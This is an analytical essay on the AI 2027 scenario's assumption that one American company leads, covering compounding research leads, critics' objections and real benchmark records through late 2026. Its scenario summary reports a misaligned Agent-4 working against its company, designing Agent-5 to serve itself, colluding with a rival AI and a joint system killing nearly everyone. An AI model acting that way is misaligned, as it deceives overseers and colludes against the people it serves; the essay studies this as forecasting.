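# One dominant American AI company: a disputed assumption in the AI 2027 scenario

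## What the scenario says about the leading company and its rivals

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It starts in mid-2025 and describes, mostly month by month, how AI companies might reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI safety and policy, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to rewrite the draft to make it enjoyable to read. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario online on April 3, 2025. The group describes itself on its *About Us* page as a new nonprofit and the scenario as its first major release.

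Almost all the important events in AI 2027 happen inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, tries to catch up with it and becomes the centre of a national project. OpenBrain's unnamed American competitors, sometimes called "trailing" companies, also try, and none of them ever catches up. Critics object that the real American laboratories are nearly level with one another, and that researchers take techniques with them when they change employers.

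The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. OpenBrain builds a numbered series of systems, each of which helps build the next.

| System | OpenBrain has it from | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | by late 2025 | no figure | the public |
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | 1.5 times, later 2 | the public from early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | OpenBrain only, until China steals it in February |
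| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 in June and 25 in August | OpenBrain; the public gets a smaller version in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | about 50 times | OpenBrain only |
| Agent-5 | November 2027, in one ending | no figure | OpenBrain, then officials, then the public in 2028 |

In September 2027 OpenBrain's tests suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones the company tried to train into it, and it seems to be working against the company. A joint committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each result. In the Race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a deal with DeepCent's equally misaligned AI. In 2030 a system the two AIs designed together kills nearly everyone. In the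 Slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 to stop using Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to a weaker design whose reasoning people can read, and builds on that design to develop a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of humans.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the Race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, then added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They recommend neither. Through the end of 2026, their forecast relies on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, they warn, events could move about five times faster or slower than in the story. The American rivals fall out of contention in 2027, during this less certain period.

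### Two ways of being ahead

A calendar lead is the number of weeks or months a follower needs to reach the leader's current ability. A capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at a given moment. If everyone improves at a steady pace, the two grow and shrink together. Once AI speeds up research, one can change without a matching change in the other, as happens in *AI 2027*.

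The third column of the table gives AI 2027's research progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier compares OpenBrain with an imaginary OpenBrain that has no AI help, though at least one critic has taken it as a comparison with rivals. AI 2027 also says that OpenBrain is moving faster than its competitors, but it doesn't put a number on that. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take. It leaves out progress from adding computing power, which AI 2027 estimates at about half of the total, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithmic progress only roughly doubles the overall pace.

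DeepCent is the clearest case of a rival that gets closer to OpenBrain in calendar time while falling further behind in capability, because AI 2027 gives figures for it. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. OpenBrain's AI multiplies its research speed by 1.5, so it covers in those six months what would otherwise take nine. By August 2027 DeepCent has stolen Agent-2 and many other secrets, and it is only two months behind. Its multiplier is now 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, but OpenBrain's has risen to 25. OpenBrain has therefore covered between 20 and 50 months' worth of unaided research in those two months. DeepCent has cut the calendar lead by two thirds, but the capability gap has at least doubled. Months of unaided research are a rough unit, since AI 2027 expects diminishing returns and eventually hard limits, but the gap clearly widens.

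An intelligence explosion is a period in which each gain speeds up the next in this way. The worry is that one company's lead might grow during such a period into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to achieve complete world domination. In the scenario, defence officials in August 2027 similarly wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several actors have comparable strength and nobody is in charge.

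Both measures are hard to judge from outside, because a company may be using a model internally that it has not released. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. They think the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had presumably been working on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 some time before releasing o1. R1 was also open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

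### The American rivals up to August 2027

AI 2027 first mentions OpenBrain's rivals in its account of late 2025, in a parenthesis that also explains why the company has a made-up name. The scenario assumes that the rivals are "3–9 months behind OpenBrain" and offers no evidence for that range at that point. OpenBrain is building the largest datacenters in the world, a network with the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the other companies are also spending heavily on giant datacenters.

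By early 2026, OpenBrain's rivals seem to have caught up. Several competing public models, one of them open-weight, match or beat Agent-0. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which its own researchers have been using since the previous year. OpenBrain had therefore been ahead even while public releases made the race look level. Much the same thing happens in late 2026. "Just as others seemed to be catching up," OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1 and easier to adapt to particular uses.

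From January 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself and concentrates on research. It also seeks the White House's favor, and AI 2027 lists the reasons in a footnote. One is that the administration might take steps to slow OpenBrain's competitors.

The May section of AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's staff working in San Francisco, where they go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The scenario therefore acknowledges that ideas leak, but the leak that matters in the story goes to Beijing through a remaining spy. Nothing suggests that American rivals gain much from their social ties to OpenBrain's staff.

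In July 2027 the trailing companies release systems that come close to matching the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They can see that they are losing and press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. It then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, which it made by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one). Even this public model is far better than anything the rivals have.

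The dates here are worth a second look. Systems that in July come close to OpenBrain's January model are a little over six months behind, squarely inside the original range of three to nine. On the calendar the rivals have not lost any ground. But OpenBrain's multiplier was 3 in January and had reached 10 by June, so the same half-year now stands for a much larger difference in ability. The authors can keep the rivals out of the race without ever lengthening the lead, provided that research really does accelerate as they describe. (The comparison is of released systems, and the rivals might be withholding something better too. The authors don't raise the possibility.)

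In August 2027, the White House draws up contingency plans in case America's lead comes under threat. Under one, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Under another, the Pentagon would attack Chinese datacenters. Neither plan is carried out in the part of the story that both endings share, so OpenBrain gets this far without absorbing its competitors. American companies together hold 70% of the world's AI computing power that month, so OpenBrain's American rivals combined still have two and a half times as much as it does.

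After that, the other American companies disappear from the story. OpenBrain's leaders argue in September about pausing Agent-4, and the committee takes up the same question in October. Both times, the case against a pause is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and nobody mentions an American competitor.

### What becomes of the rivals in each ending

The American rivals never appear again in the Race ending, and no scene shows anyone buying, closing or defeating them. The story moves on to Agent-5, the government and China. AI 2027 doesn't say what five or more large companies were doing with roughly half of the world's AI computing power while Agent-5 took over. Perhaps the capability gap had made them irrelevant by then. That would fit the logic of the story, but it is an inference. The inference matters because advanced AI systems under other owners are an obvious place to look for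 resistance, or at least for a warning.

The other American companies play a significant part in the Slowdown ending. OpenBrain has spent October 2027 training Safer-1, which speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent is closing in. The President negotiates with the heads of the other American companies, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They eventually accept a soft form of nationalisation in exchange for concessions, including a place in the project. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share rises to 50%, the figure in the August plan.

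The merger works because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They file no lawsuits, accept token payments, and join OpenBrain with much of their staff under a new governing structure. The committee that controls the AI now has five to ten technology executives, some from the merged competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. OpenBrain began as a private company with a lead, but from here on the name refers to the American AI industry under partial government control.

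In the better ending, the humans have time to stop and fix their AI because the government has used the merger to turn one company's narrow lead over China into an enormous advantage in hardware. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown, and the two run AIs of similar ability. But OpenBrain has five times the computing power, and by February 2028 it is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. In the Race ending, OpenBrain doesn't need a merger.

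### Whom OpenBrain stands for

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out any existing company, and they give the same reason for DeepCent. The device also keeps a long story manageable, but the group thinks about the race in other ways too. Their summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists wargames among the scenario's sources, and in the group's tabletop exercises people play more than one frontier laboratory, along with governments and the AIs themselves.

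The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has also written a version without the assumption. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and that this would reasonably continue through 2027. Its OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, a much smaller gap than the three to nine months in AI 2027.

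Some readers see a worse problem than simplification in AI 2027. They say that OpenBrain is a thinly disguised OpenAI, and that the story leaves out Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the rest so that the only contest left is a patriotic one with China. They also point out that a lead of three to nine months suits a company that is raising money, because outsiders can hardly check it. In one ending, the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and gives it their hardware. These readers don't allege that anybody paid for this portrayal, but they suggest that someone who has worked at OpenAI may still see the industry from its point of view, even after leaving in protest.

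Defenders reply that the story would run the same way if a different company led. They say the rivals are still there, and have little influence only because their models are weaker and speed up their research less; in the Slowdown ending, their people join the project. Defenders add that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI, that most of the other authors never worked at such a company, and that the outcome depends on whether the AI is aligned, whoever builds it. Critics fairly answer the first point by noting that Google, with plenty of cash, might use a powerful model internally and see no need to sell it, in which case the public releases in the scenario would look quite different.

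"Erased" is too strong for the shared part of the story, where the rivals match OpenBrain's public model, lobby against the company and appear in a White House plan, but it is about right for the Race ending. The portrayal of OpenBrain is unflattering and unlikely to attract investors, since its leaders ignore many warnings from their own safety team and in one branch help to bring about human extinction. Where the authors used to work does not show whether a leading company would stay ahead, and the assumption that it would may be true even if it is convenient.

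### Four claims inside the assumption

The assumption that one American company dominates combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that one company starts with a lead of three to nine months over the other American companies, counting both released and withheld models. If the true lead is a few weeks, the scenario's starting point is wrong.

AI 2027 also assumes that a lead compounds. The leading company's rivals stay about six months behind, yet they end up with no hope of catching up. That happens only if better AI speeds up research so much that six months becomes a huge gap in capability. If the speedup were weak, being six months behind in 2027 would matter about as much as it did in 2025.

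Compounding progress keeps OpenBrain ahead only if its methods don't reach its rivals. They could leak through employees' housemates, through employees who leave, and through open-weight models that follow public releases. AI 2027 has secrets flowing to China for most of the story but very little reaching nearby American rivals, and it isn't obvious why so much less should leak to them than to China.

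Computing power is the last of the four, and the one on which the two endings differ most. In the Slowdown ending, the President directs it to the leading company. In the Race ending, OpenBrain wins with a fifth of the world's supply while its American rivals hold about half. If those rivals pooled their computing power, OpenBrain's lead in algorithms would have to outweigh a large disadvantage in hardware.

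## How a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability

Max Harms, a mostly friendly critic, objected soon after publication that AI 2027 was too quick to put one American company in front. Harms expected many competitors racing each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in April 2025, in a blog post by Scott Alexander. Alexander wrote that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that the intelligence explosion they expect is fast enough to turn such a short lead into "a big gap in capabilities."

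The first sentence is true but doesn't settle much, since companies in most industries can be a few months behind without serious harm. The defence depends on the second sentence, which matters more now than it did in 2025. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland explained why the scenario has a single leader. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI was probably ahead, so by default they predicted that one company would stay ahead. The field looked closer by the time they published, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have affected the whole scenario. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. He adds that the team could probably have predicted this, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using far more computing power than anyone else.

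If the real lead is small, the scenario depends on how much a small lead is worth.

### Adding up the months

A company trains a model and uses it in its own AI research. The model writes code, sets up experiments and eventually chooses them, so the company finds better training methods sooner. It uses those methods to train the next model, which arrives earlier than it otherwise would and is better at research. A rival three months behind can do all of this equally well, but three months later, so on any given day its staff are working with a weaker model than the leader's.

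The scenario's research progress multipliers give the size of this gap. If the rival reaches every milestone a fixed number of months after the leader, the gap is the progress the leader has made in those months. That progress is the sum of the leader's multipliers for each month, measured in months of algorithmic research by a company with no AI help.

AI 2027's multipliers rise from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027. For months of 2027 with no figure in the scenario, the table below assumes steady percentage growth between the figures on either side, which gives about 16 for July. The table uses 2 for the last three months of 2026.

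| Date in the scenario | Gap if one month behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, at a multiplier of 1.5 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| End of March 2027 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| End of June 2027 | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| End of September 2027 | 50 | 91 | 114 |

A rival that stays three months behind sees the gap grow twentyfold, from 4.5 months to 91, without losing a day on the calendar.

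By the last row, the length of the lead hardly matters, because so much of the total comes from the latest month. A six-month lag puts a rival only a quarter further behind than a three-month lag. A rival one month behind still trails by 50 months of unaided work, far more than a nine-month lag amounted to in 2026, and a one-week lag amounts to nearly a year. So evidence that the real companies are within a month or two of one another doesn't by itself refute the scenario. AI 2027 could assume a lead shorter than its three to nine months and keep much of the effect.

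If a week separates two companies, one good idea or one failed training run can reverse their order, and the table applies equally well to whichever comes out ahead. The arithmetic makes it likely that some company will have a large advantage in autumn 2027, but it gives no reason to think that company will be the one that led in 2025.

### What a month of unaided research is worth

The leader's AI would be less than 91 months (about seven and a half years) ahead overall, because the multiplier leaves out computing power, the other half of progress, which keeps growing at its normal pace however good the AI becomes. Forethought's modelling study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from the same even split between computing power and software. A three-month lag at the end of September therefore means a gap of 91 months in algorithmic progress and three months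 in computing power. The average, 47 months, is a better guide to the whole gap. For a one-month lag, the average is about 25 months.

Diminishing returns further reduce the effect of faster research. Lifland told AXRP that the group's original timelines model wrongly assumed that an AI that doubles the speed of software research also doubles the rate of software progress. That is true when the AI first arrives, compared with humans working on the same problems. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so a faster team soon reaches harder ones. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI does research a million times faster than humans, but algorithms are already close to the limits of efficiency, so hardly anything improves.

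This correction does not change the sums in the table, because they compare the leader with unaided humans at the same stage of research. But a month of human research produces less progress in September 2027, after the AIs have used up years' worth of discoveries, than it did in 2025.

A hard limit on progress would weaken the argument more. The text that Manuel reposted describes a case in which ordinary research would reach physical limits after another five to ten years. AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and at September's multiplier of 50 it would take five to ten weeks. The leader would then stop, and a rival three months behind would reach the same limits three months later, closing a gap that had briefly been huge. OpenBrain faces something similar in the scenario in September, when it is about to exhaust the approach behind Agent-4 and needs a new one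 to keep making progress.

### Frontrunners before AI 2027

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Grace (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. The significance of such a lead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes longer, the two projects will overlap, but Bostrom thought the frontrunner could still gain a decisive advantage. When progress is accelerating, a project that starts just behind can be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

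In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Those nine months equal the longest lag AI 2027 gives its rivals, so a rival that far behind would only be reaching the superhuman coder stage when OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

Grace's post includes a dissent from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued that new technologies normally spread. He said that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and usually gains most by selling what it has. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. OpenBrain needs a far smaller increase because it has a fifth of the world's AI computing power. It still has a reason to sell, though, and in the story it does release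 several of its models.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts, more basically, that any single improvement could make one project's AI smarter than everyone else's, because he sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills that each need their own improvements. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalls that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He also asks why a feedback loop in which better software speeds up research should favour one project when its competitors have the same loop. A forum post on his essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes him as saying that very lumpy advances, techniques that improve abilities broadly, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare.

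Large neural networks fit Hanson's argument poorly, because one general method has improved many skills at once. But every large laboratory now uses that method, which supports his point about secrecy. On his question about feedback, the table shows that a leader with the same feedback as its competitors can still pull away from them in ability just because it started earlier, unless they keep learning what it knows.

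Years before the scenario, Kokotajlo (2019) addressed this problem in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepting for the sake of argument Christiano's view that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that since industrialisation began, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when a single iron-hulled steamship could have beaten all of them. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of between about four months and three years, which technology companies often have. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over.

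Kokotajlo supported this with a simple model in which each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that is public. The project with the most secret discoveries makes new ones fastest, so it can pull ahead of each rival even though the others together discover far more. He thought leaks would not speed up along with the research, because the people who leak and spy would still be human and work in human institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb.

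Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the first car is still three seconds ahead when both reach full speed.

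The leader benefits most when every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and 90% come from public research, most of the acceleration also reaches its rivals. The gap in ability still grows slightly, but the lead in time becomes much shorter. If everyone moves ten times faster and the leader's stock of secrets stays the same size, a three-month lead shrinks to nine days. Kokotajlo concluded that the core of his 2019 argument now pointed to something close to the opposite, that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for any one project to gain a decisive advantage. But he thought a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain one.

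### Whether the lag has to grow

AI 2027 mostly depends on a constant lag, which is enough to produce the gaps in the table. It describes a roughly constant lag, with the trailing American companies still about six months behind in July 2027.

For this to happen, the lag must not shrink, and Kokotajlo's own correction shows how much that takes. The scenario keeps the lag from shrinking by having nearly all the relevant discoveries happen inside one company. By the middle of 2027, OpenBrain's AIs are doing most of its research and the public sees only weaker versions. In reality, such discoveries may be harder to keep secret. Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, notes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware, algorithms and knowledge improve.

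Even a constant lag isn't enough to explain the Race ending. OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027, but the AIs don't kill humanity until 2030. Rivals three to nine months behind would reach superintelligence between March and September 2028, unless something slowed or stopped them. To keep them from ever reaching it, OpenBrain would need its lead to grow, or would have to shut them down during the few months it was ahead.

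Lifland expects winner-take-all effects to strengthen as AI gets very capable, even if the companies are close now, though he calls this an intuition and says he is unsure. He told AXRP that being two months ahead during a fast takeoff is "a very wide range". The leader's AI would get more out of every chip, so the leader could afford to buy chips from companies with worse AI. The leading company might also attract more talent and could use its AI to lobby the government. Government favour could matter most. If the government uses one company's AI all the time and does broadly what the company's chief executive wants, Lifland thinks that company could probably crush competitors whose systems are nearly as good.

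Kokotajlo had listed similar forces in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A project known to be in front finds it easier to attract staff and investors, more users may bring it more data, and large companies often lobby for rules that hold newcomers back. He also listed factors that work against a leader, namely leaks and the income a company gives up by not selling its best work. After finding his mistake, he added the automatic shortening of leads and wrote that the other factors would have to be very strong to overcome it. Neither he nor Lifland puts numbers on them. AI 2027 predicts a longer gap for only one rival, DeepCent, because of new restrictions on chip exports, and any loss by the American companies comes through politics.

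### How steep the curve would have to be

How fast a lead compounds depends on how quickly AI's speed-up of research increases, and estimates of that speed-up rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how long humans alone would need for each step towards superintelligence, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. Its median estimate is that humans would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human. The speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold during that step, which cuts the 19 years to a little under four months. On these estimates, a rival three months behind would be nearly a whole step behind.

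But the forecast's 80% interval for those 19 years runs from 2.3 years to 380. With the same multipliers, the step could take anywhere from about two weeks to about six years. If it takes two weeks, the leader finishes long before a rival three months behind has begun. Over six years, a three-month lead is a fairly ordinary business advantage, and the rival has time to copy, hire or catch up. The interval for the last step, to superintelligence, is even wider, from 2.4 years to a million.

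Some critics think the multipliers are too high. Steve Newman argued that the forecast assumes AI research can escape Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work still takes as long as before, the total can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt wrote that once AI is better than the best humans at every research task, no hard-to-automate tasks remain to slow research down, although a shortage of computing power for experiments still might. He conceded that Newman's point has some force earlier, when AI has mastered coding but not the rest of research.

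A reviewer for Inference Magazine disagrees most sharply with the scenario at that stage. The takeoff forecast gives a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. The reviewer, who thinks laboratories are short of experiments rather than programmers, would put it between 1.2 and 3. At a constant multiplier of 3, a three-month lead equals nine months of unaided research, which would be useful but is a tenth of the September figure.

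The AI Futures Project has moved some way towards its critics. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old forecasts that December, predicts smaller speed-ups before AI fully automates coding. According to Lifland, the new model's test for an explosion driven by software alone, with no extra chips, depends partly on how much more accumulated research it takes to make software ten times more efficient. It also depends on how much faster research goes after that gain, mainly because the AI has become better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

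Suppose each tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten times as much accumulated research as the one before. If every gain also makes research 20 times faster, the next one arrives in half the time and progress accelerates. If it makes research only five times faster, the next gain takes twice as long. A rival that stays the same number of months behind then trails by less and less in ability, even if nothing leaks. The group estimates how much research each gain takes from the history of AI since the early 2010s. It estimates how much each gain speeds up research partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and partly from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland says both parts of this second estimate are very uncertain.

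*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Under some combinations of assumptions the gaps close, while under others even a modest early lead grows without limit. In a short account of the paper, Sytsma reports running 4,000 combinations. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on the starting lead and how quickly investment adjusts, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Better AI speeding up AI progress played a part in 96% of those cases.

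The model supports AI 2027's claim that leads can compound, but more slowly than in the scenario. When an intelligence explosion drove the divergence, the median time to a hundredfold income gap was about ten years, and the fastest cases took three. Income differs from research ability, so the two timescales aren't directly comparable. The model also concerns rival blocs rather than companies whose employees share houses with each other, and it assumes that advanced AI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes control.

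Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once it noticed a lead. Slowing the leader's research and restricting its ability to expand prevented runaway dominance in over 90% of the cases driven by investment and deployment, even when the leader's income was five times the follower's. The same policy worked in only 12% of the cases where an intelligence explosion drove the gap. Acting early with weaker measures worked better than waiting to use stronger ones. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals don't ask for regulation to slow it down until July 2027, when its multiplier has already passed 10.

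## How far apart the leading American companies are

In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of the other American companies. The nearest real equivalent to that lead, in November 2026, lasted about a week. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. This is only one episode, so it may not be typical.

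### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the index because no single benchmark can compare several generations of models. Within one to three years, the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, so it no longer shows which of them is better.

The index gives each model one ability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch fits these values to all the results at once, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so Epoch can infer how much harder FrontierMath is.

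Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous best, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The points have no natural meaning, but they can be converted into time using the past rate of progress. The best score rose 14 points between April 2025 and April 2026, from 147 to 161. At that pace, five points are worth a little over four months. The best score then rose another 13 points in under seven months, and at that faster pace five points are worth two and a half months.

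Both ways of converting the gap in points into time implied that OpenAI would need months to catch up, but it took about a week. They were wrong because they compared Anthropic's new model with OpenAI's last release, which was already two months old, and OpenAI must have nearly finished its next one. A gap in points overstates a company's lead whenever a rival is about to release a new model.

### How long records have lasted

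OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year from March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The table tracks the record from spring 2025, when AI 2027 came out.

| Company with the top score | From | Model that took the lead | Time on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | o3 (147) | 7 months, level with xAI for four weeks in the summer |
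| Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155) | 6 months |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (161) | up to 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (169) | 9 or 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | about a week |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | by November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly level |

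The record changed hands five times between April 2025 and November 9, 2026. The number may be seven, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162, could have taken the record from Anthropic in the summer before Claude Fable 5.1 reached 164. Some of the margins were tiny. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024, but Epoch's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

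A company can hold a record for half a year by replacing its own models every few weeks while a rival follows close behind, so OpenAI's runs of seven and six months don't by themselves show a lead like the one in the scenario. The next table gives the calendar lead for each record with a known date, counting a rival as level once it comes within half a point.

| Record | Score | First rival to draw level | Wait |
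|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI), October 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
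| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), February 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | same day |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 2026 | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | 169 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 or 10 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | about a week |

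Rivals typically take a little under two months to match a leading model. Only GPT-5 went unmatched for more than three, so the shortest lead in the scenario's range is roughly the longest real one. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms called it "very wrong" to put the competitors three or more months behind. His own forecast was closer to the real gap. He expected rivals to be training agents less than two months behind the scenario's Agent-2 when it appeared in January 2027.

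These waits are for the nearest rival only, and the other companies trail by more. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, two weeks after other companies had passed its score. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, reached a level that OpenAI had passed almost four months earlier. xAI had shared the record in July 2025, but its Grok 4.3 Beta, also from April, was more than eight months behind. Three to nine months fairly describes how far behind Meta and xAI were that spring, but not the distance between OpenAI and Anthropic.

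In the autumn, those two still led on a second combined measure, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.2 came first with 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra came second, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon improved only slightly on the company's previous model.

### What the scores miss

Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch's ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170) and Fable 5 (158 to 169) are nearly identical. Using a new scoring method, Epoch can now estimate directly how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. So a lead of five points is probably real, but by this method Anthropic may have been nearly level with OpenAI even during the autumn weeks when OpenAI held the record.

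The order also depends on the subject. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra has the top overall score, 166 at that point, and a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software score matters more for AI 2027 because the scenario's feedback loop starts with AI that writes code for AI research. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, but the model did badly at software engineering.

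Even the trailing companies can lead on narrower work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of 50 professional tax assignments, Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 both scored slightly above GPT-6 Astra. But all three passed 6% of attempts or fewer, so the differences amount to a handful of attempts.

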